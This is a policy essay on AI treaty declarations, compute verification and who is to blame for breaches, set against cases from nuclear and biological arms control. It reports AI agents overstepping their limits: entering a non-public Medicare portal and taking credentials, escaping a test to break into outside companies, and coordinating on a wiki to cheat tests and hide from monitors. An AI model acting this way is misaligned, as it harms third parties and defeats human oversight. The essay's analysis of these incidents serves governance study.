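Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes of the stricter set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development, if necessary, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it leads the field in highly capable models, though this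 promise lapses when it no longer believes that its lead is significant. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risks under control and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, the US government had turned away from regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The company could have kept the old promise by defining the remaining safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought that would undermine the policy's purpose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, broadly accepts that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. GovAI also worries that other firms will use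 the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic changed the policy within its own rules, under which the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. If a government had relied on the old policy in a treaty declaration in January, the declaration would have been sincere when signed but out of date by March. Other governments would have been able to find out, because Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect. To prevent a firm from dropping a commitment like this, a government would have to put it into law.

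The policy also lets a model go ahead with the agreement of only a few people. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report, and the board and the trust learn of the decision afterwards. The board and the trust must approve a report only if it relies heavily on the argument that other firms' models already create much of the danger. Anthropic (2026) records an April amendment that lets the trust request an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers.

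In February, Anthropic promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. By July, under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it promised the unredacted text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest. Limiting access to the full text may reduce leaks, but it may also leave fewer people able to notice that something is missing.

Even an honest chief executive might not know whether the test results they certify are accurate. After the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. An executive who certified those results could have understated what the model could do. Anthropic also doesn't assume that executives will always be honest. For the most capable models, it recommends that developers restrict the ability of all staff, "up to and including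 the company's CEO", to get round the rules on using them.

### Staff who asked for a brake

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask for a pause. They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, so an outside agreement could let firms slow down when they otherwise wouldn't dare to. Some officials at the Bonn summit had welcomed foreign pressure for a similar reason.

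Senior leaders signed alongside junior staff. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the aim as companies. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, although its chief AI scientist had signed.

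The signatories disagreed among themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of the personal comments they attached. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

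A foreign government would therefore be wrong to treat the letter as a promise from any of these firms. Meta's chief scientist can't commit Meta to a limit on training. Even the two company endorsements contain no limit, date or duty to stop. They show that some powerful people inside the firms would probably support a treaty, which is useful to know before negotiations begin, but they couldn't serve as declarations under that treaty.

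Staff and management have differed more openly over military work. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). If a chief executive declared that the firm's models were not used for military targeting, hundreds of employees might be watching to see whether that was true.

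### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training an experimental model that it never meant to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One training task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics, but the model gained access to the non-public part of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

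According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records. The dates come mainly from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the access |
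|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the portal | |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the access while reviewing old training activity | About 8 weeks |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a publicly listed government address | 84 days |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | 102 days |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, testifies to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney | 110 days |

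OpenAI was reviewing its old training activity only because of the Hugging Face intrusion in July. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* that Albanese called Altman to express "Australia's extreme concern". OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better.

Kwon gave two explanations for the delay after August. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he says the company wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he says staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Both explanations could be true without anyone having lied. The people who found the breach seem to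 have treated it as a fault to diagnose, whereas Australia's ministers would have treated it as an intrusion by a foreign company.

If an AI treaty had required Altman to certify every quarter that none of OpenAI's models had entered a foreign government's systems without permission, he could have sincerely signed a false statement on 30 June. From mid-August, some of his staff knew facts that made it false. If the treaty had required only that the next quarterly statement be accurate, OpenAI could have waited until 30 September, almost three weeks longer than it did. To be useful, a declaration therefore needs a duty to correct it, with a deadline that starts when anyone in the firm discovers the error.

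Australia could do little to check. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. After the apology, OpenAI told the inquiry that it now monitored training in real time and had alerted the state of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. It also said it would support mandatory reporting, which the Australian government was considering.

OpenAI had to search extensively to find out what its own agents had done. Its review goes back to November 2025 and covers about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases in Australia. A chief executive can't rely on asking managers for facts of this kind before signing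 an agreement, because the managers may not know them either.

### What some employees may have known

An incident on a German website raises the possibility that OpenAI deliberately stayed silent about what its agents had done. For about two months in 2026, the agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant programming site that anyone can edit, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits and shared tips on how to cheat in tests and hide from human monitors. *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company confirmed this in early September, after Reuters had broken the story.

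*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, a narrower claim than the employees', and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress who had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face intrusion, said the company had refused to answer.

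If the employees' account is right, a declaration that left out the wiki would have been false because someone deliberately hid it, though not necessarily the person who signed. An executive who knows about an incident can let a colleague who doesn't know about it sign the form. Outsiders could not tell this from an honest mistake without internal messages or staff testimony, which is one reason for the whistleblower channels examined in a later section.

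### Tests that reached real companies

Developers give their models mock targets to test whether the models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of such a test, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's leadership was therefore able to pause training, but did so only after the agents had broken into other companies.

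According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April. The tests had produced results for months before anyone outside the company learned that some targets were real.

A developer relies on software and tests that other people built. In a letter to OpenAI, Rep. Casar's office blamed security errors by the company and its outside software suppliers. A contractor who builds a test may not know how capable the model is, and the developer may not know that the test has an open connection to the internet. Each could honestly report that its part worked as designed. A chief executive who declared that all dangerous tests took place in isolation would be relying on both the contractor and the developer's staff.

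OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI set the terms. The reviewers had a few days on site, and their inquiry covered roughly one week and excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the labs for access and want to keep it. A chief executive could truthfully say that independent researchers had investigated, but a foreign government would need to know what they had not been allowed to look at.

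### Company accounts as a model

Every large company has internal divisions, yet investors still rely on the reports it signs. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of each company listed in the United States must certify its quarterly and annual reports. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement, and that they have told the auditors about any fraud by managers and any serious weakness in the company's controls. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if wilful. Executives respond by asking the managers below them to sign similar statements.

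The same arrangement could work well for much of an AI declaration, because an auditor can check the developer's invoices for chips, data centres and electricity against its suppliers' records. The phrase "to their knowledge" is also sensible, because an executive who makes an honest mistake must correct the report but doesn't go to prison.

The comparison is weaker for training runs. A run at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty needs only about 280,000 hours of H100 time, which would cost about $560,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. If the 7,000 chips in OpenAI's review were H100s at full speed, they could finish such a run in under two days. Financial auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors. At a company with billions of dollars in revenue, a $560,000 error would be far too small to do that, so an AI auditor would have to look for much smaller discrepancies than a financial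 auditor does.

It is weaker still for the conduct of AI agents. A payment normally appears in both the company's books and its bank's, so an auditor can check with the bank. The Medicare access left traces in OpenAI's data, but Australia might never have noticed it. Even a second record can fail, as in 2020, when the German payments firm Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist, after auditors had approved those accounts for years.

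Criminal penalties don't always reach the person who signed. Richard Scrushy, who ran the American hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under Sarbanes-Oxley. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to a fraud of about $2.7 billion and testified against him. He said they had hidden it from him, and the jury acquitted him in 2005. It would probably be no easier to prove what an AI developer's chief executive knew about one training run.

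Financial accounts also describe the past, while an AI declaration may include promises about future training. American securities law mostly protects companies from liability for cautious forecasts that turn out wrong, so it offers little help with a policy like Anthropic's that changes after publication. It does require listed companies to report a change of chief executive within four business days. OpenAI was not listed in 2023, but under this rule notice of Altman's dismissal would have been due on 24 November, after he had been reinstated.

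## What verification can show about who broke the rules

When a chief executive signs a statement about a firm's training runs, foreign governments learn what the firm claims. To check whether the claim is true, they need evidence that the firm doesn't control. If it is false, they also need to establish who was behind the breach, which is called factual attribution. Even when a state is legally responsible no matter who gave the orders, a government deciding whether to trust that state again will want to know whether the state's leaders were cheating.

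Research on verification is mostly about catching breaches, and has much less to offer on who was behind them.

### Declared and undeclared uses

Inspectors checking a compute agreement have to confirm that a party's chips did the work it declared, and that no chips did undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, splits each of these tasks in two, which gives four checks.

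Suppose a firm declares a cluster of 8,000 H100 chips and says the cluster spent March running a chatbot for customers. Inspectors would check that the chips really ran the chatbot. They would also check that running it was allowed, since a firm might honestly declare a model that never had its required safety tests. Then they would compare the declared work with the cluster's capacity. If the chatbot needed only 5,000 chips, the other 3,000 could have completed about eight training runs at the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Finally, they would look for a second cluster that the firm never declared.

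A party that truly passes all four checks can't have committed a large violation. A cheating party needs to defeat only one of them, so the scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues define a large violation as one that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s working for two months could do ten runs at the draft treaty's limit, so methods that meet this standard might still miss the runs that MIRI wants to ban.

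Smaller undeclared clusters are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten compared how data centres of different sizes look from outside. The last column of the table adds the time each would take to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming this requires 280,000 H100-hours.

| Size in H100 equivalents | What is visible from outside | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres | 28 hours |
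| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | About four months |

Satellites can usually find sites in the largest size class in the table. That judgement rests on one open test, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a site is harder to find when a government is hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

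Identifying a chip's owner is a separate task from locating the chip. Epoch AI could name the owners of most frontier chips, but it matched only 15 per cent of the world's total to particular facilities, partly because it looked only for large ones.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence. They call them layers because each, if fully developed, could be enough for all four checks when the others fail.

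| Layer | What it observes | Whether it identifies who gave the order |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A chip and its workload | No, though its records might lead to the user who submitted the job |
| Network taps | A workload, through the data that chips exchange | No |
| Analogue sensors | A site or chip, through its power use, heat or electromagnetic signals | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Statements that staff volunteer | Yes, if the person saw or received the order |
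| Interviews | Statements that staff make when asked | Sometimes, if someone tells the truth or contradicts a colleague |
| National intelligence | Messages, documents, computer systems and people | Sometimes, though the agency may not share its proof |

Security features could make each chip sign a record of its work, showing which code, data and model it had used. Secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software, could stop the owner from switching the recording off. But the owner has physical access to the chip and may have a laboratory to attack it. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. If the chips now in use turned out to be too weak, replacing just four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

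A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and analysts compare it with what the declared job should produce. Engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in a data centre to capture everything that chips send to one another. Taps are also useless on encrypted traffic unless the analysts have the key.

Analogue sensors are simpler devices, but their readings need more interpretation. Verifiers would rerun random pieces of the declared work on chips they trust. This would show whether the work gives the claimed result and roughly how much power it needs. If the site drew much more power than that, its chips probably did something else as well. Verifiers could miss violations small enough to fall within the margin of error.

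The other three layers rely mainly on big projects needing many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. A later section examines how inspectors might hear from such people. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages and recruit sources without the host government's permission. An intercepted message from a minister could settle a question that sensors can't. But the government that intercepted it may withhold it to protect the source, and the other parties would then have to take that government's word.

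### What is ready in 2026

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of AI chips. Several work today. Inspectors can visit data centres, cloud companies can hand over billing records, and electricity meters can show that a site is doing heavy computing. Programs that sort a cloud company's jobs into AI training and other work have reached 95 per cent accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their jobs. In April 2026, Ansari found no published figures on how often power readings alone would wrongly suggest AI training.

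Other methods need engineering but no scientific breakthrough. One is an international register of chips. Another would locate a chip by timing its replies to servers at known locations, since no signal can travel faster than light.

The verification methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are still being researched. They include trustworthy counters inside chips and mathematical proof that a developer trained a model as it claims. Ansari cites an estimate that chip counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. If that work had begun when the article appeared, the counters would be common between late 2031 and 2034. A system that prevents chips from starting a training run until several governments jointly approve it is still only an idea.

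Work published later in the year hasn't closed the gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's data traffic for later checking. The gateway is only a schematic design, and the paper doesn't cover the search for hidden clusters. On analogue sensing, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) cites a collection of electrical readings from Nvidia H200 chips, including some taken while training was hidden inside work declared as serving users.

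A treaty that took effect now would therefore depend heavily on visits, records, people and spies. Scher and Thiergart are not very worried about this, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who can count the chips in a hall doesn't need each chip to report its own location. But the parties would have to admit the inspector, and a government is likely to find that harder to accept than a sensor.

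### Finding the run but not the order

Suppose verification technology worked perfectly. Sensors show that 3,000 chips in a provincial research park spent two weeks on an undeclared training run, and the chips' records identify the model and the user account. The electrical readings would be the same whether the account belonged to an engineer working without permission, a firm whose managers approved the run, or a company that a ministry set up to hide its involvement.

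Even a run in a government's own data centre wouldn't prove that the government was responsible for it. Malik and colleagues cite the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, on a similar point. According to the manual, evidence that an operation came from government computers is usually not enough to attribute it to that government. Officials or intruders can misuse those computers.

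Splitting a training run among several firms creates another difficulty, which Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, treats as a problem of both accounting and attribution. Inspectors would have to add the pieces together to see that the total broke the limit, and then find out who had coordinated them. Each firm might have trained a permitted piece without knowing what the others were doing.

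The method of evasion can suggest who broke the rules. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker by what they can realistically do to a chip. Commercial firms mostly alter software or disguise their computing jobs. Well-funded groups can also disturb a chip's voltage or extract its secrets by measuring its power use. States can edit a chip's circuits with an ion beam or, more worryingly, plant a weakness in an entire production run. Signs of a weakness planted at the factory would point towards a government, although an intelligence service might have acted without telling the head of state. Crude software tricks are weaker evidence of who was responsible, because governments can use them too.

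Baker and colleagues list attribution among the wider challenges for verification. They ask how to tell whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame, and whether a government backed a company's violation. They propose requiring providers and governments to report violations. A cloud provider should usually notice a forbidden run on its own chips before foreign inspectors do, and a government should notice one on its own territory. Suspicion falls on the customer if the provider reports the run, and on both if it doesn't. The same reasoning applies to a firm and its government.

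Baker and colleagues present the suggestion only as a possibility, in a few lines. It also assumes that the provider or government could have seen the run. A provider that hosts one third of a split run may have nothing to report. Koopmanschap and Barten don't develop the idea because their analysis leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### Reading a government's silence

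A hypothetical example shows how much foreign monitors could learn from a host government's report. The monitors detect an undeclared training run and wait two days before complaining, to see whether the government reports it. They start with three possible explanations: the leadership directed the run, a firm acted alone, or the run was legal but someone failed to declare it properly.

| Explanation | Probability at the start | Chance of a government report within two days | Probability after a report | Probability after silence |
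|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-directed | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| A firm acting alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Reporting error | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities using new evidence. To find the probabilities after a report, the monitors multiply each starting probability by the matching chance of a report, which gives 0.01, 0.25 and 0.21. They then divide each result by the total, 0.47. For silence, they do the same with the chances of no report (0.95, 0.5 and 0.3), which gives 0.19, 0.25 and 0.09, and divide by 0.53.

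A report nearly clears the leadership, lowering the probability that it directed the run from 20 to 2 per cent. Silence raises the probability from 20 to 36 per cent, but a firm acting alone is still the most likely explanation. If the monitors treated silence as proof of the leadership's guilt, they would be wrong nearly two times in three.

An innocent government could have many reasons for saying nothing. It may not know about the run. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover that its model had entered the Medicare portal, so two days is very little time for a firm to notice a problem and tell its government. The national authority might also know but need permission from the foreign ministry or the army before telling anyone abroad. The test therefore partly measures how fast a government works, so a slow but honest government can look worse than it should.

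The result also depends on what the monitors believed beforehand. An official who started with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would put the chance of state direction at 69 per cent after the same silence. Two agencies in the same government could therefore disagree about the same evidence even if both calculated correctly.

More evidence helps if it comes from a different source. Suppose the monitors learn that a state electricity company gave the site a special power line. They put the chance of such a line at 0.6 if the state directed the run, 0.2 if the firm acted alone and 0.1 if there was a reporting error. Together, the silence and the power line raise their estimate that the state directed the run from 20 per cent to 66 per cent. This assumes that the two clues are independent within each explanation. If the same obstructive provincial governor had arranged the power line and blocked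 the report, the monitors would be counting his behaviour twice.

A government that knows the rule can exploit it by reporting its own secret run when discovery seems likely, blaming a firm and announcing an investigation. The monitors would then put the chance of state direction at 2 per cent. If governments that direct secret runs had learned to report them 90 per cent of the time, the correct figure would be 28 per cent, higher than before the report. At a reporting rate of 57.5 per cent, a report would be no evidence either way about the leadership's involvement. A cloud provider could do the same by turning in a customer whose run it had helped to arrange.

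Monitors can make it harder for a government to stage a report by keeping their own findings secret and checking whether the report matches them. They can also ask for things that a guilty government would not want to give up, such as every copy of the model, the payment records and private access to the engineers. A government could hand over a scapegoat and keep the model, so monitors have little reason to trust a report if the government gives up little of value with it.

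Waiting two days is also risky, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s could start a run and pass the draft treaty's limit before the monitors said anything. Daley warns that a scheme that finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning. The monitors might do better to demand an immediate halt and judge the government by how fully it cooperates, even though they would never learn whether it would have reported the run unprompted.

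All the probabilities in the example are guesses. No compute treaty has ever operated, so nobody knows how often governments would report violations on their own territory, or how their reporting would change once they knew that others were counting the reports.

### Why finer evidence costs more

Evidence about who decided to break the rules is in the records that governments and firms most want to protect. To find out whether a ministry ordered the run in the research park, investigators would want to see the ministry's budget, the cluster's booking records and the messages between officials and engineers. Those files might also reveal which other sites do military work, how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis and how the firm builds its best models.

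Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control in general is what political scientists call the transparency-security trade-off. Monitoring has to show enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it puts the state's security at risk. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states keep arming even though each would prefer a deal.

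One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors for years, and many foreign officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators found no stockpiles. The obstruction was poor evidence of hidden weapons because Saddam had other reasons for it. He wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had such weapons, and he feared that inspectors would help his enemies find him. That fear had some basis, because American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services.

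The trade-off is milder for simple technical questions. Baker and colleagues want checks to run inside secure computers that both sides have examined and that release very little, perhaps just a yes or no. Such a computer could check whether a run stayed below the limit without showing anyone the model. It would be much harder to design a program that reads a ministry's correspondence and reliably determines whether the minister knew. Somebody has to judge what an ambiguous message meant, and that person will learn other things from reading it.

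When a finding is unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating in steps. The verifier might ask for an explanation, then inspect the suspect site and its staff more closely. If doubts remain, more people could examine the firm's declarations, beginning with its own employees and perhaps ending with foreign inspectors reading its code. In an emergency, the verifier could ask the party to switch the chips off during the investigation. This approach reserves intrusive access for the rare cases that seem to need it, but a verifier with questions about the leadership is likely to go straight to the most intrusive steps.

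Daley proposes a safeguard called "filterability". An inspection should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this is possible for advanced computing when one side is a hostile state. Better AI may make it harder, because a government could store records that look harmless today and analyse them years later with stronger tools.

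Access also benefits some parts of a government and harms others. A foreign ministry may gain a treaty, while the armed forces and firms give up their secrets. Daley expects opponents at home to point to any remaining uncertainty and demand stricter checks on the other side. If that side asks for the same access in return, the armed forces have more reason to object, so a technical improvement can make agreement less likely. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), however, the uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

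The United States and the Soviet Union faced a version of this problem in 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that summer didn't cover underground tests. An AI treaty could exclude military data centres in the same way, which would protect each army's secrets but give a government that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do it.

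## How other parties respond when only part of a state has cheated

When monitors find an illegal training run, they may conclude that one firm or ministry was probably behind it. Other governments then have to decide whether to punish the whole country, only the people responsible, or nobody. States may learn to cheat through firms if the response is lenient, but if it is harsh, a government that can't fully control its firms may decide that the treaty isn't worth the risk.

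No AI agreement has forced anyone to make this choice yet, but governments have faced something like it over nuclear, biological and missile-defence technology.

### Germ weapons under a civilian cover

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then built a huge secret programme to develop the weapons it had renounced. Much of the research took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officials described as civilian. According to slides from the University of Maryland (2019), a small directorate of the General Staff was responsible for the military part, and the commission that supervised all Soviet weapons projects had oversight. Several branches of the state therefore carried out the breach, and most could see only their own part of it.

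Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, used internal Kremlin papers to establish which leaders knew about the biological weapons programme. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov and Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, all took part in discussions about keeping it hidden. What Mikhail Gorbachev knew is less clear. In May 1990 Zaikov sent him a letter about the programme at his request. Hoffman describes the letter as so selective that officials were evidently lying to their president as well as to foreigners. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later claimed that Gorbachev had approved an ambitious plan for the programme in the 1980s. Both accounts could be partly true, since a leader can approve a programme without learning what it does.

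Western governments had suspected a breach since 1979, when anthrax killed people downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. They got much better evidence in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain.

The United States and Britain responded quietly. President George H. W. Bush did not mention the programme when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. In May 1990 the two countries' ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow, and Secretary of State James Baker privately handed Shevardnadze a paper on the subject. That August, Shevardnadze told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the programme in 1992. According to Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The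 Soviet biological weapons program* (2012), Gorbachev had tried to end it, but the American and British governments never obtained clear evidence that he succeeded.

### A radar in the wrong place

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build large early-warning radars only along their borders, facing outwards. A radar deep inside the country could help direct a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty was meant to prevent. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 465 miles from the nearest border.

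Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose where to build the Krasnoyarsk radar, according to two former Soviet arms-control experts whose account Michael Krepon relays in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). A legal site in the far north would have been much harder and more expensive to build on. Officials prepared a cover story that the radar was meant to track objects in space.

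Ustinov sat in the Politburo, so the leadership of the time took part in the breach. Accounts differ on when Gorbachev's government, which inherited the radar, learned the truth. In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that it had taken "some time" for the leadership to learn the radar's full history. He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, calls the claim dubious. A Central Committee official had acknowledged the violation in an internal memo in December 1986, and in November 1987 Shevardnadze had signed a memo that proposed seeking American concessions in return for action on the radar.

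American satellites spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, without any help from a defector. Shevardnadze later compared its size to an Egyptian pyramid. By 1986 the CIA had correctly concluded that it was an early-warning radar and that Soviet planners had put it there to save money, but that finding stayed secret until 2000. In public, President Reagan's supporters used the radar to argue for an American missile defence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*.

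The American government demanded that the Soviet Union tear the radar down. Gorbachev offered to stop construction for a year, and Secretary of State George Shultz refused. After reviewing the treaty in 1988, the United States said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, and it considered calling the radar a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to leave the treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). In private, American officials also looked for ways to make it easier for the Soviet Union to back down. The U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* included the option of letting the Soviet Union build a space facility on the site. In September 1989 Shevardnadze promised Baker that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar, and a month later he admitted the violation in public.

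### Two tenths of a gram of uranium

In early 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a South Korean state laboratory, used lasers to produce about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. Its enrichment averaged 10 per cent and peaked at 77 per cent, not far below the level usual in weapons. South Korea broke its obligation to declare this material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

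According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the South Korean government told inspectors that about 14 scientists had taken part and that only KAERI's president had authorised the work. Kang, Suzuki and Hayes likewise report in *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (2004) that KAERI did not tell its own ministry about the work until June 2004. But the government had refused to let inspectors visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and when it admitted them in March 2004, it did not let them take samples. The ministry would have behaved this way if it was hiding something, but also if it believed its scientists and disliked inspections it had no duty to accept.

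South Korea's Additional Protocol, a new inspection agreement, took effect in February 2004. It required a much fuller declaration within 180 days and gave inspectors wider rights to take samples. KAERI's staff expected the sampling to reveal traces of uranium from the experiments, so they confessed to the ministry, and the ministry told the IAEA in August.

The IAEA's governing board expressed "serious concern" that November, noted that the quantities were small, and welcomed South Korea's cooperation (IAEA (2004)). It made no formal finding of non-compliance and did not report the case to the UN Security Council. South Korea tightened its controls on nuclear material and gave its atomic scientists special training, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004).

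Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, criticized the board's leniency in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009). He called it an "unfortunate precedent" and thought that politics had influenced it. A harsher article, Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), argued that South Korea had done everything Iran had done and had enriched uranium to a higher level, yet only Iran faced an indefinite investigation. That comparison gives too little weight to scale, because Iran had secretly begun building an enrichment plant for thousands of centrifuges.

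### A scientist with his own customers

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's effort to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so his exports did not breach it. The case is still useful because other governments had to decide whether to blame Khan or Pakistan.

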